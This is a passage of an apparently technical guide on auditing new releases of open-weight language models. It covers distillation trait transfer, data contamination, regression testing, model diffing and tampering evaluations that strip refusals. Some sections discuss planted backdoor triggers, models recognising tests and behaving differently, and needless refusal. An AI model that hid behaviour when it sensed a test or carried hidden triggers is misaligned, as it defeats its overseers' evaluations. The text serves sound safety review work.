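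Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights. If the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ, a student that imitates the teacher's outputs, with errors measured as squared differences, takes a first step proportional to JᵀJΔ. Here J is the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The inner product of this step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, but never away from it. The text used for imitation affects J but cannot reverse the sign. This result holds for one small step and does not by itself predict how much of a trait a student will acquire in full training.

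In experiments, a trait passed from one model to another trained on its output only when the two shared a base model or had closely matched ones. A point release trained on its predecessor's output would meet this condition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar arrangement, in which the developer trained a separate safety teacher from its own pretrained model, then used distillation to combine what this teacher and another teacher had learned. In such a case, a reviewer should ask for test results on the teachers as well as the final model.

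Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments with Qwen and Gemma models, the transfer depended on how many weights were added, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system message. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system message from its training and 12.9% with no system message, compared with 8.9% before training. They studied harmless preferences, so their results do not directly address the finding about bad behaviour.

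*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) then reported the opposite. In Pythia-160M, a very small open model, traits passed from teacher to student even when all the weights were trained, and the two did not need to share starting weights or an architecture. The two studies used different models and methods, and it is unclear which is closer to a commercial training run.

It would be hard to test for every trait a student model might have picked up from its teacher. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes acquires a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's known fault can miss it. Researchers have also searched the data for the signal that carries a trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists methods that pick out the suspicious part of a dataset, and one that compares several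 datasets for the same task to keep the model from showing a trait. This last method does not stop the model from learning the trait, and it works only if most of the datasets are clean.

Keeping a written record takes less work than any of these methods and is useful whoever turns out to be right. For each set of model-written text, the record should include the exact version of the model, the system message, the filters and the date. If someone later finds a fault in a teacher, the developer can look up every dataset that teacher wrote and every model trained on any of them. Text collected from the web is harder to trace because the people who publish it rarely say that a model wrote it. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's output, could help identify such text. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites research in which such a pattern survived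 in a student trained on the marked text.

### What outsiders can recover from the weights

People without access to a model's training data can sometimes show that it contained a particular text. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which researchers often use to study mathematical reasoning. They suspected that the training data included MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and let it continue.

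Given only part of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8% and 2.4%, respectively. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Some endings are easy to guess, and even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems when given 80% of the text. The comparisons with Llama and the newer problems are therefore more convincing evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 in training than its completion rate alone.

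This contamination had affected other research. Several studies had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had only helped the model recall memorized answers. They could not tell how the MATH-500 problems got into the training data, though copies on GitHub are a likely source.

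The gpt-oss files also contain traces of the models' training text. Some entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary are phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. On its own, this shows only that such phrases were common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes a way to check whether a model was also trained on them. The model receives each entry as a single unit, without its individual characters, so it should be able to translate the phrase only if that entry appeared in its training data. The test used 50 Chinese entries with unusually large numerical representations in the published weights, with four requests to translate each. The larger gpt-oss model translated some of them correctly every time, including a phrase for watching pornography for free, and failed on many others.

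OpenAI's models may have learned these phrases from GitHub rather than from adult websites, because programmers publish lists of them there for others to block. The phrases that the models recognised tended to appear on GitHub more often. One reader objected that the size of a representation depends on many things besides the training data. This objection weakens the method of choosing the 50 phrases more than it weakens the translation test.

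Both methods can show that a model was trained on particular material, but they cannot rule this out, because a model may not have memorised a text it was trained on and outsiders have to guess what to look for. Outsiders therefore could not use these methods to confirm OpenAI's claim that it filtered out hazardous biology.

### The European summary and fully open models

Since 2 August 2025, any new general-purpose model on the EU market must come with a public summary of its training content, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* traces this duty to Article 53 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template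 for the summary as a "common minimal baseline". The summary is also meant to help people enforce copyright and data protection law, so the Commission did not design it mainly for safety reviews.

The Commission's template has fields for the provider, the model, the types and overall size of the training data, a version number, and links to earlier versions of the summary. The links are the most useful part for a reviewer, who can use them to compare what a developer declared for two successive models. If the older model came out before the duty to publish a summary began, there may be nothing to compare until August 2027.

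A fully open model allows much more review. O'Brien and colleagues published their training data, filter code and models, and withheld only the documents that the filter had removed. The developers of Pythia, an earlier family of open models, also published copies of the models saved during training. Souly and colleagues used these copies to restart the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and test a second planted behaviour, without training a new model from scratch.

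| Question | European summary | Weights alone | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the sources change? | In outline | No | Yes, if both versions are open |
| Does the data contain test questions? | No | Sometimes, if the model memorised them | Yes, by searching |
| Does it contain known illegal images? | No | No | Yes, by hash matching |
| Did the hazard filter work? | No | Partly, by testing the model | Yes, by searching the data and testing the model |
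| Did one source cause a behaviour? | No | Rarely | Yes, by retraining without it |

Publishing a full dataset can spread private details or illegal images, as LAION-5B did. Publishing everything that a biology filter removed would also give people who want to misuse that material a ready-made collection. A developer that keeps its data private for such reasons could still let an independent auditor run the searches on the developer's machines and publish the results. The auditor would need the inventory, the filter settings and the record of model-written text, which are far easier to assemble during training than afterwards.

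## Comparing the new model with its predecessor

Even a complete record of the training data doesn't show how a new version behaves, so reviewers should also compare it with the version it will replace. They can start with regression tests, which run a fixed set of prompts on both versions to check whether anything got worse. They can then use model diffing to look for changes that nobody thought to test for.

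### Giving both versions the same test

A regression test is useful only if nothing differs except the model. The reviewer gives both versions the same prompts, system message, tools, reasoning effort and length limit, and runs each with its own chat template. If the developer has also changed the default settings, the reviewer runs the new version twice, once with the old settings to isolate the effect of the new weights and once with the new defaults to see what most users will get.

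Both models' answers also have to be scored the same way. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so another language model judges them. Reusing the scores from the previous release can mislead if the judge has changed since. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) report a disagreement between judges in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, where they tested whether a fine-tuned model assumed that its users were women. On English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the assumption more often in the original model, while Gemini 3 Flash found it more often in the fine-tuned one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also inconsistent when two answers contained the phrase "especially for women" in nearly the same context, counting only one of them as assuming a female user.

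Reviewers can reduce this problem by keeping the old version's answers, scoring both sets with the same judge and checking a sample by hand. Some qualities, such as flattery, have no clear pass mark, so the judge can instead compare both answers to a prompt and pick the one that shows more of the quality. Kempf and colleagues did this without telling the judge which model they expected to show the behaviour, and they randomised the order of the two answers in case the judge favoured one position.

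The table suggests six measures that cover most of the faults described earlier.

| Measure | Prompts for both versions | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Plainly malicious requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Answers that give real help |
| Needless refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process | Refusals |
| Flattery | Questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user | Answers that change to agree with the user |
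| Code security | Programming tasks with and without an irrelevant phrase about the customer | Programs with a known type of vulnerability |
| Politically contested topics | The same questions in several languages | Refusals and one-sided answers |
| Agent behaviour | Tasks with tools in a simulated environment, some with planted instructions | Harmful tasks completed, planted instructions followed, files changed without need |

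Reviewers need to read the results for harmful compliance and needless refusal together, because a developer can easily improve one while making the other worse. If a new version's refusal rate rises by five percentage points on both malicious and harmless requests, the model has become more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

A fixed set of prompts also becomes less useful as developers train their models to correct the failures it reveals. The results are more reliable if reviewers keep part of the set from the training team and replace some prompts for each release. They also need to run the new prompts on the old version so that they can compare the two models' results.

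### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the new version gives no harmful answers to 300 malicious prompts. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident only that the model fails on fewer than about 1% of such prompts. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten browser-attack tasks, but with so few tasks, it might still refuse up to 26% of similar ones by the exact formula.

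Detecting a change between versions takes more prompts than this. If the old version fails at a rate of p₁ and the new one at p₂, the number of prompts needed for each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). To detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 prompts per version. With only 300 per version, a reviewer would detect that rise about 30% of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the report also states how large a difference the test could have detected.

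The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. Since both versions receive the same prompts, the reviewer may need fewer prompts with McNemar's test, which counts only those on which one version fails and the other doesn't. Suppose the new version also fails on three quarters of the prompts that the old version fails on. With the same failure rates of 2% and 4%, the versions then differ on 3% of prompts, and about 590 prompts are enough to detect the difference.

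Repeated answers to the same prompt add less information than answers to new prompts, because a model that fails on a prompt once will often fail on it again. If the reviewer collects m answers to each prompt and the correlation between them is r, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With a correlation of 0.5, ten answers to each of 100 prompts provide only as much information as about 180 independent answers.

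Running thousands of long agent tasks costs too much. With around 30 tasks per version, a reviewer can reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise in harmful completions from 10% to 40%. Reading the records of individual runs therefore helps, because a reviewer may notice a new kind of behaviour there long before the totals differ.

False alarms become more likely as the number of tests grows. Six independent measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have about a 26% chance of producing at least one when nothing has changed. Repeating the test on fresh prompts is a good way to check a suspicious result.

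Running more trials will not expose a hidden behaviour, such as the one Souly and colleagues planted, if none of the prompts contains its trigger.

### Asking a language model what changed

Unknown faults are hard to find by examining a single model. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing competitions in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases, and some teams failed after tens of hours. Comparing the model with an earlier version narrows the search, because the reviewer can ignore whatever the two have in common.

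Kempf and colleagues tested a method that requires only the models' answers. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and gathered one answer to each from both models. The method then has four steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. Software removes the models' names from these descriptions and groups similar ones together.
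3. A language model summarises each group as a hypothesis that further answers can test.
4. The method assigns the hypothesis to whichever model showed the behaviour more often. It discards the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of the differences.

The result is a list of hypotheses such as "the new version gives shorter answers". Kempf and colleagues evaluated them with five measures. Frequency is the share of 500 new prompts on which the behaviour appears. Accuracy is how often, in those cases, the judge attributes the behaviour to the model that the hypothesis names, so guessing would give about 50%. Language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness and for abstraction. The abstraction rating separates a remark about punctuation from one about the model's general conduct. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the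 original 1,000 prompts.

Earlier researchers combined frequency f and accuracy a in a single score, equivalent to f(2a − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The difference matters in a safety review because the rare but consistent change could be serious, while the other may be little more than noise.

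One experiment used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which made the model behave badly more generally. The method found that this model gave unethical or dangerous advice. That hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The fine-tuned model also wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, and this difference appeared on far more prompts. A reviewer who read only the most frequent differences would have learned about the length and might have missed the dangerous advice.

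Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They gave both models' prompts and answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for features that were active more often for one set of answers than for the other. The two methods performed similarly overall on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The simpler method usually had a higher acceptance rate and produced more abstract hypotheses, with average abstraction ratings of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the feature-based method.

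The feature-based method was better at detecting small details. When Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, it detected an increase in mathematical notation that the simpler method had picked up only indirectly. Its hypotheses about this pair were also more accurate, at 72.3% compared with 63.4%. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. None of these changes was dangerous, and they are the sort one would expect between two ordinary releases, but Google had not documented them.

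Neither method detected that a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 had learned to treat its users as women. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this behaviour, and even on those, both the fine-tuned and original models rarely showed it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods are not yet reliable enough to use alone as an audit. They suggest choosing prompts that target the behaviour of interest, but this helps only if the reviewer already has some idea what it might be.

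### Letting an agent write its own prompts

An AI agent that designs its own prompts can look beyond a fixed sample. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that questions two models for up to ten rounds and can request up to five answers to each prompt. It is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. The researchers ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, starting from different prompts.

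The result most relevant to safety is that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused potentially unsafe requests with a short standard message, whereas its successor, 2.5 Flash-Lite, sometimes complied. In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. The researchers checked some of the findings and say they held up. The Flash-Lite result doesn't show how often the newer model complied or whether the requests were actually harmful, so a reviewer would follow up such a finding by properly testing how often the model complies with harmful requests.

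Google DeepMind also gave the agent two copies of the same model to check how often it reported differences that didn't exist, and it rarely did. Another test used a model with hidden instructions, such as to answer in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent often discovered the behaviour but was worse at working out what triggered it. It also almost always did better than a similar agent that could query only the changed model, at least for subtle changes such as answers that were 10% longer. This supports using the old version as a reference.

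Like the methods with fixed prompts, the agent failed to find the altered Gemma model's assumption about its users. It instead reported other real differences, such as shorter answers and missing explanations. Google DeepMind attributes the failure to the test model, because the fine-tuning had changed much more than the intended behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the test, but real post-training also has many effects at once, and a dangerous one could be hidden among them.

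### Comparing what happens inside the models

A reviewer who has the weights of both versions can also compare their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The same concept may have a different numerical form in each model, which makes direct comparison difficult. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use the technique on models with different architectures, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

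The researchers gave both models the same text, half from the web and half from conversations, and recorded the activations in a middle layer for 100 million matching tokens. The models sometimes split text differently. If one treated "1989" as a single token and the other split it into "198" and "9", the researchers matched the whole number and kept the activation of its last token.

An encoder then represents each pair of activations as a combination of about 200 active features from a dictionary of 131,072. From these features, a separate decoder for each model tries to reconstruct that model's original activations. If Xᴬ and Xᴮ are the activations of models A and B, F is the strength of each feature and Wᴬ and Wᴮ are the decoders, training reduces the total error

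‖Xᴬ − F Wᴬ‖² + ‖Xᴮ − F Wᴮ‖²

A feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces both terms, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features and neglect those that only one model has. This is a disadvantage for someone looking for differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into a shared section and a section for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder minimises

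L = Σ (‖Xᴬ − Fᴬˢ Wᴬ‖² + ‖Xᴮ − Fᴮˢ Wᴮ‖²) + αL_aux

Here Fᴬˢ contains only the shared features and those reserved for model A, and Fᴮˢ contains only the shared features and those reserved for model B. The last term, with α = 0.03, reactivates features that have stopped responding to any text. Since the features reserved for A cannot affect the reconstruction of B, training does not push them to become shared.

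The researchers first tested the new design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. It found more of those concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually also had more false positives. They consider this acceptable in a safety review, where overlooking a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

The researchers tested what a feature does by changing its strength while the model was answering, which is called steering. They replaced the activation x with x + k·s·d, where d is the feature's direction, s is the greatest strength they had observed for it, and k is a number they chose, positive to amplify the feature or negative to suppress it. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the feature probably helps cause that behaviour and is not merely active at the same time.

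### What the crosscoder found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They set aside 5% of the dictionary for each model's own features.

Researchers found a feature in Qwen3-8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, but it gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed the feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. They also found narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries. In a Llama model, amplifying another feature turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

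The researchers measured the effects of the two main political features on 30 prompts each, with a language model as judge. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. They also translated each feature into the other model's activations without using the crosscoder, but the translated features did not produce the same behaviour.

In the other comparison, the DeepSeek model had a similar Communist Party feature. This is only partly independent confirmation, since that model is built on Qwen3. The gpt-oss model had a feature that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, though it mostly invented them. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

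The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for political features because of earlier research, but they say they had not known about this difference in copyright refusals.

The main political findings were fairly stable across five crosscoders trained with different random starting points or dictionary sections. The Communist Party feature in Qwen appeared in all five, and the feature for American superiority in Llama appeared in four. The narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending appeared in only two or three, so a reviewer who trained a single crosscoder could easily have missed them.

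### False positives, cost and intent

Most of the features in each model's own section did not correspond to a meaningful difference. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, more than 9,000 of them were active and could be interpreted. Jiralerspong and Bricken used another language model to select 602 that might matter for safety. Many of these concerned hacking, violence or sexual content, and similar features often appeared in both models' supposedly exclusive sections. The two models also refused requests on these topics in similar ways. Apparently they represented the same concept differently, and the crosscoder wrongly classified it as exclusive to each.

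A high exclusivity score did not mean that a feature was important. The features with the maximum score included one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen. Reviewers therefore need steering and ordinary tests to find the few features that affect behaviour.

Comparing models of this size took a modest amount of computing. Recording the activations took three processors about a day, and training each crosscoder took one processor another day. Interpreting the features took about 500,000 requests to a Claude model for each comparison, or roughly four per feature. The largest of the four models had about 20 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has more than 35 times as many. A larger model would take more computing and might need a larger dictionary, which would mean more features to interpret. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) says that the company has not yet applied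 this method to frontier models.

A more basic problem for someone reviewing a point release is that Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble, in preliminary experiments, using their crosscoder to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Anthropic suggests that such a comparison might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before its release. The suggestion is reasonable, but nobody has demonstrated it on that update, which is closer to the fine-tuning case than to a comparison of Llama with Qwen. Flattery may also be spread across many features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken derived a direction for sycophancy in Llama by another method, the most similar crosscoder feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 (1 would be a perfect match).

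Other methods are better suited to comparing versions of the same model. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal on interpretability, describes a method that tracks how a dictionary's features change as researchers fine-tune a model in stages. The method isolated the features linked to planted behaviours, including one that made a model write vulnerable code. It needs each stage's training data as well as the weights, so for most open-weight models only the developer could use it. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between two models' activations. Outsiders could do this for any two versions whose weights they have.

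None of these methods can show whether a difference is intentional. Anthropic notes that the features in the crosscoder study could come from deliberate training or arise unintentionally from the data. The reviewer has to ask the training team, or look for a plausible cause in the data inventory and reward signals. An important change that the developer did not intend and cannot explain is a good reason to delay publication.

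### When the model recognises a test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether activations differed between tests and normal requests in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For every layer of each model, the researchers computed a probe, a simple measure meant to tell the two apart using only the activations. The best probe generally worked better in larger models.

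The probe results are limited evidence about how models behave. They show that the activations contain information about the type of prompt, but not that the model uses it to hide anything. Larger models usually have more layers, so taking the best result from any layer gives them more chances of a high score. The researchers also left Qwen models out of the main analysis after finding unusual patterns in them, and those models did not follow the trend.

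A new version might score better than its predecessor only because it recognises the test more often. Reviewers can check for this by writing two sets of malicious requests, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like ordinary use. If the old version complies with 4% of each set, and the new one complies with 1% of the benchmark-like requests but still 4% of the others, the improvement probably won't carry over to real users. The new version may have recognised the test, or its refusal training may have covered only benchmark-like requests.

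A reviewer who has the weights can also try changing the model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* cites research in which steering strengthened or weakened this awareness. If the model complies with harmful requests more often when the reviewer suppresses that awareness, the ordinary test result was too favourable. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic also used model diffing while training Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track when behaviour related to test awareness emerged.

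### From cheap checks to costly ones

Reviewers can begin the comparison without running the model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) presents TRACE, a method that scores the difference between a new version's weights and those of a trusted base model by comparing it with reference examples of harmful and harmless fine-tuning. In one set of tests, TRACE achieved an AUROC of 0.991, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen harmful version above a randomly chosen harmless one about 99% of the time. The check takes little compute once the reference examples exist, but someone has to make them first. TRACE looks for training to comply with harmful requests, so there is little reason to expect it to reveal flattery or political bias.

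Reviewers then use a script to measure average length, stray characters and common refusal phrases in a few hundred answers from each version, which takes minutes. The results can also show that a model has changed more than the developer claims.

The full regression test requires more computing. Running 1,140 prompts per measure on both versions would produce 13,680 answers across six measures, though pairing can reduce the number and agent tasks will need a smaller sample. A developer should be able to afford this for every release. The method that Kempf and colleagues tested adds relatively little to the cost because it needs only 1,000 ordinary prompts and a language model to read the answers.

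An agent that writes its own prompts is worth adding when the post-training has changed substantially, or when quicker checks find a difference nobody can explain. Several runs are better than one long run because they start in different places.

Comparisons of internal activations come last because they take the most specialised work and produce many false leads. They are most useful after a large change to training, or when the reviewer has reason to suspect a behaviour that ordinary prompts do not bring out. For a point release, a method designed for two versions of the same model is a better choice than a crosscoder. When any of these searches finds a real problem, the reviewer can write prompts that reproduce it and add them to the regression test for the next version.

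## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

Before publishing a model, the developer runs a tampering evaluation to find out what other people could turn it into. The developer modifies a copy roughly as a capable attacker would after publication, then measures what the copy can do. Comparing two versions of the model doesn't show this, because it only shows how each behaves as the developer made it.

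### Why ordinary tests give only a lower bound

One of OpenAI's tests consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. A reviewer who saw only the 0% score would not have known how well the model could answer the questions.

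Suppose that s(m) is a model's score on a dangerous task after modification m, and that M(B) is the set of all modifications an attacker with budget B could make, including no modification. The worst case is then

C(B) = max s(m), over all m in M(B)

Testing the published model measures its score only without modifications. The worst-case score, which is the highest someone could reach by modifying the model, cannot be lower than this but can be much higher. A tampering evaluation tries more modifications and keeps the highest score. This brings the estimate closer to the worst case, but it is still a lower bound because nobody can try every possible modification.

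Removing a model's refusals mostly uncovers abilities it already has, while further training can add new ones. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on developing attacks, although Z.AI used the same base model for both. Few attackers have Z.AI's resources, but testing GLM-5.2 alone would not have shown how much more its base model could gain from further training.

Tampering tests can also help predict whether attacks that leave the weights unchanged will succeed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used hostile prompts and changes to the models themselves to attack models that had undergone safety training or unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks they had held back. A model that is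 easy to tamper with may therefore also be vulnerable to untried jailbreaks. Since the correlation held only for some attacks, a reviewer still needs ordinary jailbreak tests.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The first detailed published example is Wallace and colleagues' August 2025 study of gpt-oss. They note that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. They wanted to know how gpt-oss-120b's dangerous capabilities compared with those of existing models, and how far a skilled attacker could increase them.

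Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The researchers studied biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for severe risks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the danger threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

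The researchers first made a version of the model that complied with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its performance on general science questions. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in each domain. They compared these with three open-weight models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

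The table shows how the version trained for biology performed on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
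| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Significantly better than all three |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. The modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI's own comparisons showed they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. The estimate of how much risk gpt-oss would add fell during the study because other developers had released new models.

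The extra training achieved much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and tested it on held-out professional-level ones. Its improvement was within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI puts the model three percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

One reason is that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Access to a web browser, which had helped in biology, helped little here. The model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Other methods, including training on successful solutions from another model, added no more than four percentage points.

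Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly. They modelled the share of challenges solved within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success per attempt and α allows for the fact that repeated attempts often fail in the same way. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

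OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified models did not reach "High" capability in either domain. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capability but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish, though OpenAI also considers likely attackers and available safeguards in its process.

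These conclusions apply to a model from 2025. The cyber training achieved little largely because gpt-oss was a weak agent, and newer models are stronger. Kimi K3, for example, once completed a full simulated attack on a company network. It would be risky to assume that further cyber training would be just as ineffective on such a model.

### How to judge a tampering evaluation

A reviewer can start by checking whether the testers worked as hard as a capable outsider would. OpenAI used its best training methods, which few attackers could match. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their agent tools were simple. They had no training examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. An attacker who was worse at training models but had better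 data might have got further on some tasks.

Testers should write down their assumptions about the attacker before the tests begin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure, data and money, but not how many people the attacker has or how long they work. Tests of a very large model should assume more than a hobbyist's budget. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

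The testers should also have tried several kinds of modification. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning and briefly tried other approaches for cybersecurity. Casper and colleagues list many more, including merging models, removing parts of the network and changing the number format. They say researchers have not yet tested these adversarially against safeguards designed to resist tampering. A reasonable minimum would be one version with refusals removed, one trained further in each field the developer is worried about, and one fine-tuned on harmless data, since ordinary users can weaken safeguards by accident. The reviewer should look at the highest score, because an average would hide the most successful attack.

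The choice of comparison models also affects the result. Wallace and colleagues modified gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, and gave it a browser that most of the others lacked. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than the others, which makes their finding of a small added risk more credible. If a developer instead compared an unmodified new model with modified older ones, the new model would look safer than it is, which could hide a real increase in risk.

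The choice of o3 as the closed comparison model is less helpful. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" in biology, so a lower score than o3's was reassuring. But OpenAI had recently treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Comparing gpt-oss with ChatGPT Agent would have shown how far gpt-oss was below a model that OpenAI already handled as dangerous.

The tests should use the final release candidate. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and said its capabilities were similar to those of the final version. The model card reports results for the release version. On the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, the modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 in the paper but below o3 in the model card. This small difference did not affect the conclusion, but it could have mattered if the score had been close to a limit for publication.

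Outside experts can improve a study if they review it while it can still be changed. OpenAI gave METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session for questions. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as most urgent. It added training data on finding faults in laboratory protocols and created the test that uses unpublished protocols, whose answers the model could not have seen online. It did not adopt the urgent recommendation to use stronger agent tools in every test, because it expected little further gain.

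### Claims that a safeguard is durable

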